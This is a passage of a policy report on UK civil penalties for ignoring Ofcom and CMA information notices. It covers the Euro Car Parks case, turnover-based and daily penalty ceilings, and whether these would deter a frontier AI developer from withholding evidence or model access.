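# Civil penalties for failing to comply with UK regulatory information notices, and what would deter a frontier AI developer

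## Information notices and the penalties behind them

An information notice is a regulator's legal demand for information or documents by a set date. In the UK, Ofcom, the communications regulator, uses notices to enforce online safety law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses them in competition, digital markets and consumer cases. The data protection regulator has a similar power. A company that refuses to answer, answers late or answers falsely risks a civil (or administrative) penalty, which is a fine that the regulator imposes itself, without a criminal trial.

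A company can be fined for failing to answer an information notice even if it has done nothing else wrong, and a regulator may send a notice simply to find out whether there is anything to investigate. For most companies the penalties are probably a procedural matter, but they matter more where a company holds nearly all the evidence about its own conduct. If the fine for hiding a document is smaller than what the company would lose by handing it over, a company that thinks only of money will hide it. Heavier penalties elsewhere in the law will then do little, because the regulator never gets the evidence it needs to impose them.

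### What a regulator can demand

Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom demand any information it requires for its online safety work. Under the Act, each notice must state what information Ofcom wants and why, the form and time of the reply, and the consequences of not complying. The recipient need not be suspected of wrongdoing or regulated by Ofcom. According to Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), a notice can go to anyone who appears to have the information or to be able to generate it, and it can cover documents held outside the UK.

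Because Ofcom can require a company to "generate" information, a notice can demand more than existing records. Ofcom can order the company to run a test of its systems or algorithms, for instance by processing test data that Ofcom has supplied, and can require it to let an authorised person watch the results remotely in real time. The demand must be proportionate to the use Ofcom will make of the answer, and Ofcom does not expect to require open-ended or continuous tests. A notice cannot demand legally privileged material (broadly, confidential legal advice).

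Ofcom usually sends a draft notice first, so that the recipient can object to unclear questions or an impossible timetable. The recipient of the final notice is legally required to give complete and accurate answers by the deadline. Ofcom expects an established business to acknowledge the notice, search everywhere the information might be held, explain any gaps, and have a suitably senior manager sign off the reply. It grants extra time only for good reason, such as technical problems or the unexpected absence of a key employee.

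The CMA's consumer law power has a similar reach. The law firm Blake Morgan notes that the CMA can send notices to businesses and individuals in the UK or abroad, including customers and suppliers of the company it is investigating, provided they have a connection to the UK. Until April 2025, the CMA generally had to ask a court to compel an answer in consumer cases. Since then, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) has let it fine companies directly.

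### One notice from receipt to reply

The car park operator Euro Car Parks was the first company to pay attention to that change too late. The CMA's *Final enforcement notice to Euro Car Parks Limited*, dated 10 December 2025, sets out the chronology. On 25 July 2025 the CMA sent an information notice, addressed to one of the company's directors, to its registered office by tracked post and by hand. The CMA asked the company to confirm receipt by 31 July and to answer by 5pm on 4 September. The company did not confirm receipt. CMA staff emailed on 4 and 20 August, but the company had still not responded when the deadline passed.

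The next day a CMA employee hand-delivered a second letter, which set a new deadline of 12 September. The person who took it said that staff had already passed copies of the notice to the director. The company missed that deadline too. On 20 October the CMA issued a provisional notice, a formal warning that it was considering a fine and a direction to comply, and this prompted the company to start answering. It sent the first batch of answers 60 days after the original deadline and the last on 4 December, three months late. Six days later the CMA fined it £473,000.

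A company can avoid such a fine if it had a reasonable excuse. Euro Car Parks argued that its officers had taken the CMA for fraudsters and blocked its email addresses. They pointed to the August email's urgent tone, exclamation mark, "many thanks" and request for a director's address. The CMA applies an objective test, asking whether the failure was caused by an event that was genuinely unforeseeable, unusual or beyond the company's control. It replied that the messages came from official government addresses, that fraudsters rarely deliver by hand, and that nobody at the company had phoned to check. One officer did check the provisional notice at once, partly because it contained the word "enforcement".

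As of March 2026, Euro Car Parks had appealed to the High Court and did not have to pay the penalty while the appeal was pending, unless the court ordered otherwise (CMA case page, *Euro Car Parks Ltd fixed penalty*, 2026). The CMA had not opened any consumer law investigation into the company.

### Four ways of failing

Euro Car Parks did not reply at first, and then replied late. A company can also refuse openly, or reply on time with something untrue. These failures leave the regulator in different positions, so a penalty that suits one may be useless against another.

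Open refusal is the easiest kind of non-compliance to detect, because the company announces it. A company that refuses openly would presumably rather pay the fine than disclose the information. The penalty therefore has to exceed what the secret is worth to the company and keep growing while the company holds out. Otherwise the company can pay once and keep the secret. But some refusals are legitimate, because a company may believe that the material is privileged or that the regulator has exceeded its powers. A heavy penalty that accrues while a court decides the point would punish companies for using their rights.

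Silence is harder to interpret, because a regulator cannot tell from the outside whether a letter was lost or deliberately ignored. Euro Car Parks insisted that it had no strategy of ignoring the CMA. The CMA did not find one either, but it called the company's conduct reckless and still placed the breach in its most serious category. Where the cause is poor handling of post, an early and clear warning may achieve more than a large fine. The warning to Euro Car Parks worked within weeks, but this is only one case, involving a medium-sized company with no obvious reason to resist.

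Slow-walking means complying late, in part or in stages to delay the regulator without openly refusing. It is probably the most attractive option for a well-advised company, because each step can look reasonable. Ofcom sometimes asks for staged answers when it needs part of the information quickly, so they are not suspicious in themselves. The CMA estimated that Euro Car Parks had delayed the regulator's enquiries by nearly two months, during which any unlawful practice would have continued. A single sum for missing the deadline does little to deter slow-walking, since a company that is already late gains nothing by hurrying. The penalty has to rise with the length of the delay until the answer is complete, or a company could stop the increase with a token reply.

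When a company gives a false answer, the regulator does not know that anything is missing, so it has no reason to start a penalty that grows each day. Some false answers will never be discovered, so the penalty for those that are must be much heavier to deter lying. The criminal offences in the Online Safety Act follow this logic. According to Ofcom, a provider that fails to comply with a notice faces a fine and a court order, but has a defence if it could not reasonably have met the deadline and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. People can be imprisoned for destroying the information, encrypting it so that Ofcom cannot understand it, or knowingly or recklessly giving materially false information. Ofcom can also make a company name a senior manager, who then risks personal prosecution for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent these offences. Once Ofcom has fined a company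 for a false answer, it can no longer prosecute the company for it.

The same worry explains why the CMA was cautious in its Euro Car Parks decision. It accepted that the company had by then answered every question, but declined to certify the answers and reserved the right to act again if they turned out to be incomplete or misleading.

### Punishing the past and pressing for an answer

A penalty for withholding information can be punitive or coercive. A punitive penalty is imposed for a failure that has already happened, and the company owes it even if it complies the next day. A coercive penalty is meant to make the company provide the information, and the company can stop it at any time by doing so.

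The CMA treated lump-sum and daily penalties separately in the Euro Car Parks case. In October 2025, when the company had still not responded, the CMA proposed both, with the daily penalty meant to secure timely compliance. By December the company had answered, and the CMA dropped the daily penalty but kept the lump sum. It refused any further reduction for cooperation because it considered dropping the daily penalty a very substantial discount already.

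That is a sensible use of a threat, but it has a drawback. The CMA held that the company had remained liable for a daily penalty until at least 4 December, but charged nothing for those days. If companies come to expect this, the daily penalty will put pressure only on those that hold out to the very end, and a company that intends to comply eventually can delay. The CMA also made the threat late, issuing the provisional notice 46 days after the deadline.

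Parliament has used three designs for these penalties, often in combination:

- A fixed-sum cap is a maximum stated in pounds, the same for every company.
- A turnover-based maximum is a percentage of the company's revenue, so the ceiling rises with the size of the business.
- A daily penalty grows for each day that the failure continues.

In consumer cases the CMA can impose a lump sum of up to £30,000 or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, plus a daily amount of up to £15,000 or 5 percent of daily turnover. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can impose up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue (as defined for that purpose), whichever is higher. The CMA calls a lump sum a "fixed" penalty even when the maximum is a percentage of turnover, as it was for Euro Car Parks.

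### The Macrory principles

The usual UK starting point for judging a civil sanction is a review that the government commissioned from Richard Macrory, a law professor, in 2005. It grew out of an earlier review of inspection and enforcement by Philip Hampton. As Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators* recounts, Hampton had found that businesses quite often did better by paying the fine than by complying, because the penalty regimes were slow and comparatively weak. Macrory looked at 56 national regulators and 468 local authorities, and found many of them heavily reliant on criminal prosecution, which was slow and tended to end in small fines. Macrory (2006), in *Regulatory Justice*, proposed six principles. A sanction should aim to:

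1. change the offender's behaviour, so that the business moves back into compliance;
2. eliminate any financial gain from non-compliance;
3. respond to the particular offender and the particular problem, with punishment and public stigma where they are called for;
4. stay in proportion to the offence and the harm;
5. restore the harm, where appropriate;
6. deter future non-compliance, by the offender and by others.

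Macrory meant these principles as guidance, not binding rules, and did not rank them. The principle on restoring harm applies only "where appropriate" because he accepted a point from the Financial Services Authority, then the financial regulator, that it is not always possible to quantify an identifiable person's loss from a breach. The harm from withheld information is also often hard to quantify, and a regulator cannot recover six months lost to delay.

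Removing the financial gain is the hardest of the six to apply to an unanswered notice. A factory that skips a pollution filter gains roughly the price of the filter, but a company that withholds a document might gain by avoiding a fine for whatever the document reveals, by making sales for another half-year, or by keeping a trade secret. The regulator cannot estimate any of these gains with much confidence because it has not seen the document. Macrory accepted that the gain is sometimes difficult to calculate and pointed to agencies, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, that had developed methods for doing so, but those methods do not obviously work for withheld documents. Proportionality can also favour a smaller penalty, since the visible harm from one late reply may be slight even when the gain is large.

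Macrory recommended letting regulators impose administrative fines on businesses that ignore statutory notices, as an alternative to prosecution. The CMA's 2025 power takes a similar approach. He also recommended no upper limit on penalties that a regulator sets case by case, but the Online Safety Act and the DMCC Act both set maximum penalties. A capped penalty can remove the gain from withholding information only when that gain is smaller than the cap.

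### Why the question arises for AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within government, tests the most capable AI models, often before release, with the consent of the companies that build them, known as frontier developers. It cannot issue anything like an information notice, so a developer that declines a test misses no legal deadline and risks no fine. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access returned after 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer take it for granted. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on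 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has rejected a law requiring independent testing. The closest precedent for compulsory access is Ofcom's power to order a test of an algorithm, which it can use only for online safety. A wider power would need a penalty behind it, and the September episode suggests that this penalty might have to outweigh the wishes of a developer's own government.

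## Fixed sums and turnover-based maximum penalties

Until the end of 2024, the CMA could fine a company a lump sum of up to £30,000 for ignoring an information notice in a competition, merger or markets case, plus up to £15,000 for each day the failure continued. These fixed caps applied "irrespective of the turnover of the business", as the CMA noted in its consultation document *Administrative Penalties* (2024).

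A company with $50 billion of annual revenue takes in about $1,585 every second. At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the maximum fine of £30,000 is roughly $40,000, which the company would take in within about 25 seconds. If it refused to answer for a whole year and the CMA charged the full daily amount, the total would be £5.5 million, or 77 minutes of revenue.

Answering a notice can cost more than that. In February 2026 Ofcom sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for detailed data on content moderation. X claimed that answering its notice would cost millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). The High Court rejected the companies' argument that the notices were disproportionate. The CMA's old caps never applied to online safety notices. But if X's estimate was even roughly right,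 a company facing a similar demand under a £30,000 cap could have saved money by paying the fine instead of answering, even if it had nothing to hide.

### How the fixed caps went

The Enterprise Act 2002, which covers mergers and market investigations, let ministers set the caps by order, but no higher than £30,000 for a lump sum and £15,000 a day. Going higher required a new Act of Parliament. Schedule 10 to the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* raised the lump-sum maximum for businesses to 1 percent of worldwide turnover. The old limits still apply to people who do not own or control a business, for example when they ignore a merger notice.

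The CMA's final policy, also called *Administrative Penalties* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2025. In it, the CMA says it wants the threat of a penalty to make every party take compliance seriously. It needs accurate and complete information quickly because it has to decide merger and markets cases within statutory timetables and has a general duty to act as soon as is reasonably practicable. If a company withholds information, the investigation may cost more and take longer, and consumers may suffer in the meantime. At worst, the CMA could decide a case differently than it would have with the full evidence.

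Those are reasons for having a penalty at all, and they would apply equally to a flat one. The case for scaling it with turnover is that it has to deter the largest parties too. Even before the reform, merger law scaled the penalty for a different breach. The CMA could fine a business up to 5 percent of its global turnover for breaking an interim measure, such as an order to keep the merging businesses separate during the investigation. A company with $50 billion in turnover therefore risked a fine of $2.5 billion for breaking such an order, but a lump sum of no more than £30,000 for refusing to tell the CMA whether it had done so.

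Parliament had already set the percentages in the Act when the CMA consulted on its policy in July 2024, so the consultation was about how the CMA would use its new powers. The consultation outcome, *Administrative penalties* (2024), lists 13 responses, including ones from Amazon, NatWest, Santander UK, the Coalition for App Fairness and several large law firms.

The use of turnover met more direct resistance in online safety. Ofcom consulted on its fees and penalties between October 2024 and January 2025, and one concern raised was that a maximum penalty based on worldwide revenue could be disproportionate for a provider with only limited UK operations. The Conservative peer Viscount Camrose later repeated this concern in the House of Lords. Ofcom uses the same revenue figure to calculate the fees that companies pay towards its costs, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some respondents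 asked for a cap on those fees.

### The present maxima

Schedule 13 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets the online safety ceiling. Section 88 of the DMCC Act, *Amount of penalties under section 87*, sets a 1 percent ceiling for digital markets notices, and the same limit applies to the CMA's powers in competition, merger and markets cases. Euro Car Parks was subject to the consumer ceiling.

| Power | Maximum lump sum for ignoring a notice | For a company with $50 billion of revenue |
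|---|---|---|
| CMA competition, merger and markets cases, before 2025 | £30,000 | about $40,000 |
| DMCC Act: competition, merger, markets and digital markets cases | 1 percent of worldwide turnover | $500 million |
| DMCC Act: consumer cases | £30,000 or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | $500 million |
| Online Safety Act: a company fined over a regulated service that it provides | £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | up to $5 billion |
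| Online Safety Act: anyone else | £18 million | about $24 million |

The Online Safety Act maximum has to cover the lump sum and any daily penalty together, whereas the CMA's powers cap the two separately.

As the last row of the table shows, the 10 percent ceiling applies only where Ofcom fines a company over a regulated service that the company itself provides. Ofcom can send notices much more widely. An AI developer that supplies a model to a social network might, for example, receive a notice about how the network uses the model. On the wording of the Schedule, the developer's maximum penalty would be £18 million, however large the developer was. That sum would ruin a small supplier, but the $50 billion company would receive that much revenue in a little over four hours. The Online Safety Act's maximum for third parties therefore has the same weakness as the CMA's old caps, though it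 is 600 times as large.

### Ignored notices and substantive breaches

Under Schedule 13, a company that ignores an Ofcom notice about its own service faces the same maximum penalty as a company that breaks its safety duties. The DMCC Act instead caps penalties at 1 percent of turnover for ignoring a notice, 5 percent for breaking most of the orders and commitments that the CMA uses to fix a problem, and 10 percent for the most serious substantive breaches, such as a large technology company breaking the conduct rules that the CMA has set for it.

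The CMA treats a penalty for ignoring a notice as mainly about interference with its work, and a penalty for a substantive breach as more about the specific harm to competition, which can be very large. This distinction probably explains why the maximum is lower for ignoring a notice, although the CMA offered it only as a reason for calculating the two penalties by different methods. A late reply rarely costs consumers anything directly, while a cartel can overcharge them for years.

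Another reason 1 percent may be enough in merger cases is that the CMA can extend the deadline for its own decision if a merging company fails to answer a notice, whether or not the company has a reasonable excuse. Merging companies usually want a quick decision, so withholding information mostly works against them. A social network doesn't have this problem, since it can keep running its service while it stalls Ofcom. An AI developer would be in the merging company's position only if it needed a regulator's approval before releasing a model, which UK law does not require.

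The case for the equal ceiling in the Online Safety Act is that platforms can hold evidence Ofcom cannot get elsewhere. Ofcom used notices to ask Meta, TikTok and X how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content, which nobody outside the companies can count. In a competition case, the CMA can often get evidence from customers and rivals or by inspecting a company's premises, but Ofcom may have no case without the platform's data.

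When the maximum fine is 1 percent of turnover for ignoring an information notice and 10 percent for the underlying breach, a company can reduce its expected fines by hiding evidence. Suppose it has a document that would certainly lead to the full 10 percent fine if disclosed. If it withholds the document, it pays 1 percent for ignoring the notice and, with probability *q*, another 10 percent because the regulator proves the breach anyway. Withholding costs 1 + 10*q* percent on average, which is less than 10 percent whenever *q* is below 0.9, so a company that considers only money would hand over the document only if the regulator had at least a 90 percent chance of proving the breach without it. If both maximums were 10 percent, withholding would cost 10 + 10*q* percent on average, which is never less than the cost of disclosure.

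This is a crude calculation. Actual fines may fall far below either ceiling, and a daily penalty or a prosecution for destroying documents could mean a much heavier penalty for withholding. But the DMCC Act's 1 percent ceiling is also the maximum lump sum for conduct much worse than silence, including concealing, falsifying or destroying evidence and giving the CMA false information. For a company with a serious breach to hide, most of the deterrent therefore has to come from the criminal law or the daily penalty.

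One objection to the equal ceiling is that notices go out in large numbers, often to companies that nobody suspects of anything, and many failures come from carelessness. A threat of 10 percent of revenue over an ambiguous question might encourage companies to challenge notices in court, or to send the regulator far too many documents so that nobody can accuse them of leaving something out. Ofcom might also be unable to impose fines near a very high ceiling, because Schedule 13 requires any penalty to be proportionate to the failure. It is hard to imagine Ofcom defending a fine of several billion dollars for a reply that arrived a month late.

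If the requirement that fines be proportionate already protects a careless company from an enormous fine, a high maximum penalty does that company little harm, and the regulator can still use it against a company that deliberately conceals something serious. A low maximum gives the careless company slightly more certainty, but it also limits the fine for deliberate concealment. The high maximum therefore seems the better choice where the company holds nearly all the evidence. An unreleased AI model is an extreme example, because outsiders cannot test it unless the developer lets them.

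Parliament departed from the 1 percent ceiling at least once in the DMCC Act itself. The very large technology firms that the CMA designates as having "strategic market status" must report certain mergers to it. This is a duty to provide information, and the CMA groups it with information notices as an "investigatory requirement". Yet the maximum penalty for failing to report is 10 percent of global turnover, according to a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. A plausible explanation is that the CMA knows when a firm has not answered a notice and can follow up, but may never learn of an unreported merger.

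### Which revenue counts

The maximum penalty under the Online Safety Act depends on a company's qualifying worldwide revenue as well as the percentage, so two companies of the same size can have very different maximums. Ofcom's *Guidance on qualifying worldwide revenue* (2025) defines this as all worldwide revenue that arises in connection with the relevant parts of a provider's regulated services. The relevant parts are those where people may come across content from other users, search results or certain kinds of pornography. The regulations containing this definition came into force on 8 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Qualifying Worldwide Revenue) Regulations 2025 enters into force*.

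Many companies have revenue that comes only partly from a regulated service, and they must divide it by a "just and reasonable" method. When the House of Lords debated the regulations in September 2025, the government's spokesman, Lord Leong, gave the example of Apple, which sells hardware as well as online services (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Stevenson, an accountant, asked why the regulations did not use "true and fair", a standard that accountants have debated for years but know how to apply. Lord Leong admitted that "just and reasonable" was new to him too. Ofcom was still consulting on what it meant, and published its final guidance that November.

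The division could matter a great deal to an AI developer. Viscount Camrose said in the same debate that Ofcom had indicated that both search services and user-to-user services can include AI chatbots. Some of a developer's subscription revenue may therefore count. Revenue from businesses that build the model into their own software probably would not, at least if the developer itself runs no search or user-to-user service.

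If a fifth of the $50 billion company's revenue comes from the relevant parts of regulated services, its qualifying worldwide revenue is $10 billion and its maximum penalty is 10 percent of that, or $1 billion. If only $100 million qualifies, 10 percent is $10 million, which is less than £18 million, so the maximum is £18 million (about $24 million). The company's maximum penalty for the same refusal could therefore be anywhere from about $24 million to $5 billion, depending on how much of its revenue qualifies.

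Turnover under the DMCC Act includes all revenue from inside and outside the UK, even from business unrelated to the investigation, so the $50 billion company's maximum penalty for a digital markets notice is $500 million. If less than a tenth of a large company's revenue qualifies under the Online Safety Act, 10 percent of that revenue is less than 1 percent of its total turnover, and its maximum penalty is lower under the Online Safety Act than under the DMCC Act. A developer that earns most of its money from selling to businesses may well be in this position.

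Ofcom can hold a provider and another company in its group jointly and severally liable, which lets it collect the whole penalty from either of them. The maximum penalty then becomes 10 percent of the entire group's revenue, whether or not that revenue relates to a regulated service. A group here includes parent, subsidiary and sister companies. If a developer with $10 billion of qualifying revenue belonged to a group with revenue of $400 billion, its maximum penalty would rise from $1 billion to $40 billion.

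The rule makes it harder for a group to protect itself by running its UK service through a small subsidiary, but it can also produce odd results. Baroness Humphreys, who supported the regulations for the Liberal Democrats, acknowledged a concern that adding up revenue across complex groups might create anomalies for some providers. For instance, if Ofcom found a conglomerate's parent company jointly liable for the group's small chat forum, revenue from its large supermarket business would count too.

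The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* is less explicit about groups in its penalties for ignored notices. For substantive digital markets breaches, it refers to the turnover of the group if the company belongs to one. For ignored digital markets notices, it refers to "the person's turnover", and for merger notices, to the turnover of the enterprises that the person owns or controls. Read literally, the merger formula covers the recipient's subsidiaries but not its parent, which would give the CMA a good reason to address its notice to the parent. The practical difference may be small, because competition law usually treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one "undertaking" if they operate as a single economic unit, though a company with a lot at stake would presumably contest this.

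Ofcom bases its maximum penalty on the company's revenue in its most recent complete accounting period, scaled to a full year if that period was shorter or longer. If a new company has not finished its first accounting period, Ofcom estimates its revenue for that period. The fees that companies pay to Ofcom use an older figure, from the calendar year two years before the charging year begins, as CMS's *Online Safety Act* explains. The choice of year makes little difference for a mature company, but it can matter for a fast-growing AI developer. Such a developer might have reported $20 billion in its last full accounts and be earning at a rate of $50 billion a year by the time Ofcom fines it. Its maximum penalty would be $2 billion, or 4 percent of its current annual revenue.

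The DMCC Act left the details of calculating turnover to regulations, which the government had not yet made when the CMA consulted on its policy in 2024.

A company has some incentive to report a low figure for its qualifying revenue. Lord Leong told the Lords that fees would be roughly 0.02 to 0.03 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, so the $50 billion company would pay $10 million to $15 million a year if all its revenue qualified. Its maximum penalty is several hundred times as large, but it may never have to pay a penalty, whereas it is certain to pay the fee. A company might therefore choose its method of dividing revenue mainly to reduce the fee, which would also lower its maximum penalty.

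Ofcom can send an information notice to check the company's method of calculating qualifying revenue. The company could ignore that notice too, and Ofcom would then lack the figure it needs to calculate the maximum fine for ignoring notices. Under the Act, if Ofcom and the company disagree about the amount of qualifying revenue, Ofcom determines it.

### Worldwide revenue and the Meta case

All of the turnover-based ceilings would be much lower if they used only UK revenue. If the $50 billion company earned 5 percent of its revenue in the UK, a 10 percent ceiling would fall from $5 billion to $250 million, and a 1 percent ceiling from $500 million to $25 million.

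Lord Leong defended the use of worldwide revenue by saying that online services are global and that the Act applies to any service with links to the UK, wherever the company is based. He also said Ofcom thought its approach to penalties would be a suitable deterrent. Viscount Camrose accepted that using worldwide revenue brought consistency and made under-reporting less attractive. He asked whether anyone had formally assessed the effect on providers with small UK operations, and what would prevent excessive penalties for genuine mistakes. Lord Leong did not answer either question in the debate.

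Meta has since challenged Ofcom's approach in court, arguing that it is disproportionate and unlawful and could produce fines larger than any UK regulator has ever imposed (Claims Journal, *Meta Challenges UK Regulator Over Online Safety Fees, Fines*, 2026). Sir Mark Warby and Mr Justice Nicklin heard the case in October 2026. *Ruth Kennedy and Rupert Paines in Online Safety Act JR* (Hickie, 2026) lists Epic Games and the Computer and Communications Industry Association among the interveners, outside parties the court allowed to take part.

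*Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Meta's argument that fees and penalties should reflect the regulated services in the countries where they operate. Meta's lawyer said that Ofcom's method could leave companies such as Meta bearing "the vast majority of Ofcom's costs", even though the law covers many other services. Meta also challenged the group rule, saying that a calculation based on UK revenue would still allow substantial penalties. Ofcom answered that it had struck a careful balance and that the rules set only the maximum fine, not the fine a company will actually receive. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation intervened on Ofcom's side. Alexandros Antoniou, a media law lecturer, thought that Meta's broadest challenge would be hard to sustain. The court had not given its judgment as of 30 October 2026.

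Meta's argument seems stronger for fees than for penalties. A fee contributes to the cost of regulating services in the UK, so it is reasonable to argue for dividing it according to UK business. A penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by not complying, and that gain may extend beyond the UK. If a document shows that a product is dangerous, keeping it from Ofcom may protect the company's sales in every country. The same applies to a test of an AI model, since a developer generally sells much the same model everywhere.

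Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act requires one definition of qualifying worldwide revenue for both fees and penalties, and lets Ofcom adopt a different one only where it finds companies jointly liable. If the court decided that worldwide revenue was the wrong basis for fees, it would probably be the wrong basis for the ordinary penalty ceiling too. The CMA's ceilings would not be affected, because Parliament wrote in the DMCC Act that turnover outside the UK counts. In the Online Safety Act, Parliament used the phrase "qualifying worldwide revenue" but left Ofcom to define it.

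### Companies with little revenue

Several of the UK maxima are set as "a fixed sum or a percentage, whichever is higher". The fixed sum stops the maximum from falling towards zero when revenue is low, but it does not oblige the regulator to fine anyone that much.

The DMCC Act's consumer powers have three such floors. The maximum penalty for ignoring a notice is £30,000 or 1 percent of global turnover, whichever is higher. This rises to £150,000 or 5 percent for breaking an undertaking, which is a formal promise to the CMA (under the section that follows on from *Monetary penalties under section 189*), and to £300,000 or 10 percent for breaking consumer law itself (Lyne, 2025, *The DMCC Act and consumer protection*). In each case, the fixed sum is higher only for a business with turnover below £3 million. The Online Safety Act's floor is much higher, at £18 million, and 10 percent of qualifying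 revenue exceeds it only when that revenue is above £180 million.

The CMA's maximum penalties for businesses in competition, merger and digital markets cases have no fixed-sum floor, so the reform cut the maximum for the smallest companies. A firm with turnover of £1 million used to face a lump sum of up to £30,000 for ignoring a competition notice, and now faces up to £10,000. For a business with no turnover, 1 percent of turnover is zero, which would leave the CMA to rely on its other powers. This is probably a minor problem in ordinary competition cases, where a company with no sales is unlikely to be doing much damage to a market.

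It could matter more for AI. Viscount Camrose raised a version of the problem in the Lords debate, pointing out that many chatbots generate very little revenue and that AI often loses money for the large organisations that build it. He asked whether a chatbot's qualifying worldwide revenue could be negative, and what would happen then. Parallel Parliament records no answer from the minister.

The maximum depends on revenue, not profit, so for a developer that spends $80 billion to earn $50 billion, it is still calculated from the $50 billion. The harder case is a developer that has built a very capable model but has not yet started to sell it, or gives it away. Such a company may have raised $5 billion from investors while its turnover is close to zero, in which case its maximum lump sum under the DMCC Act's competition powers would also be close to zero. If it provided a regulated service,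 the floor in the Online Safety Act would allow a penalty of up to £18 million, or about half a percent of the money it had raised. To reflect what the company could afford, or what it stood to gain by refusing, a maximum would have to be based on its funding, spending or market value, and none of these UK maxima is.

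## Daily penalties for continuing refusal

Both the CMA and Ofcom can impose daily penalties on a company that keeps refusing to answer, but the CMA can start charging earlier and Ofcom usually stops after two months.

### How the CMA's clock runs

Sections 87 to 90 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* contain the rules for digital markets notices, and the CMA's powers in competition, merger and markets cases follow much the same pattern. Before imposing a daily penalty on a company that has missed a deadline, the CMA has to serve a provisional penalty notice and give the company a chance to respond, usually within two weeks. Daily penalties can run only from the day the CMA serves that provisional notice.

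If the company has still not responded after the two weeks, the CMA can impose the penalty in a final notice, charging for the days since the provisional notice as well as for future days. The amount stops growing at the start of the day on which the company first complies. The CMA can choose an earlier day, even after imposing the penalty, but the Act sets no other limit on the number of days or the total.

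An appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, suspends the duty to pay, as the CMA notes in its penalties policy. But section 90 does not list an appeal among the events that stop the daily penalty from accruing. A company that appeals, still withholds the information and loses may therefore owe daily penalties for the whole period, including the time the appeal took.

The CMA can impose a daily penalty alone or with a lump sum. If it imposes both, it must consider whether they are proportionate separately and together. Under its policy, the CMA favours daily penalties where speed matters most, for instance in an investigation with a statutory timetable. For an egregious or persistent failure, it may combine the two to reach a total that neither could reach alone. Section 88 plainly allows either or both for digital markets notices, although one entry in the policy implies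 that only a lump sum is available. That entry cites a provision about other breaches.

Daily penalties mostly do not apply to false answers. In competition, merger and markets cases, the CMA can impose only a lump sum for false information, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table* lists only a lump sum for consumer cases too. Section 88 allows a daily penalty for a false answer in a digital markets case, but the CMA could not charge it for the time before it discovered the falsehood and served a provisional notice.

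The CMA can also fine the senior manager a company named as responsible for its reply to a digital markets notice, if that manager fails without reasonable excuse to prevent the breach. The maximum is £30,000 plus £15,000 a day. The daily penalties for a month's delay could reach £450,000, which is a small sum for a large company but a large one for most managers, unless the company paid it for them.

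### What 5 percent a day adds up to

The maximum daily penalty for a business is 5 percent of its worldwide daily turnover. For digital markets notices, section 88 counts the whole group's turnover if the company is part of a group.

If daily turnover is annual turnover divided by 365, a penalty at the maximum rate reaches 5*n*/365 percent, or *n*/73 percent, of annual turnover after *n* days. It therefore equals the maximum lump sum of 1 percent after 73 days. For a company with $50 billion of annual revenue, the maximum daily penalty is about $6.85 million, roughly 340 times the £15,000 a day that the CMA could charge before 2025.

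| Days charged at the maximum rate | Share of annual turnover | $50 billion company, daily penalty only | With the maximum lump sum added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.41 percent | $205 million | $705 million |
| 60 | 0.82 percent | $411 million | $911 million |
| 73 | 1 percent | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 182 | 2.5 percent | $1.25 billion | $1.75 billion |
| 365 | 5 percent | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |

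These totals matter when a company is hiding a document that would expose it to the full 10 percent fine for a serious breach. With only a 1 percent lump sum, hiding it would often be cheaper than handing it over. Suppose the CMA can't prove the breach without the document, and charges the full daily rate on top of the full lump sum. Withholding it for *n* days then costs 1 + *n*/73 percent of turnover, which reaches 10 percent after 657 days. If the CMA has an even chance of proving the breach some other way, the break-even point falls to 292 days.

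A daily penalty can therefore remove the advantage of hiding evidence, but even at the maximum rate this may take most of a year or longer. The CMA would also have to keep its demand in force for that long. A company that expects the CMA to settle or close the case within a few months would still have reason to keep refusing.

The CMA typically takes turnover from audited accounts, so its daily maximum, like Ofcom's ceiling, lags behind the current turnover of a fast-growing company. An AI developer whose last accounts showed $20 billion would face at most $2.7 million a day, even if its turnover had since grown. For a developer with no turnover, the daily maximum for a competition or digital markets notice would be zero, as would the maximum lump sum.

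Daily penalties are a better deterrent for consumer notices, where the maximum is £15,000 a day for any business with annual turnover below about £110 million, and higher for larger businesses. A developer that has not started selling would face a maximum lump sum of only £30,000, so nearly all the pressure would have to come from the daily penalty. Schedule 17 to the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also lets a court order penalties up to the same limits, payable to the body enforcing consumer law.

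### Ofcom's 60-day limit

Under section 137 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can impose a daily penalty only in a confirmation decision, which is its formal finding that a company has broken the law. The decision must also order the company to comply. Before issuing it, Ofcom has to send a provisional notice and consider the company's response. The decision can require the company to answer an information notice immediately, in which case the daily penalty can begin the day after the decision. Unlike the CMA, Ofcom cannot charge for the days between the provisional notice and the decision.

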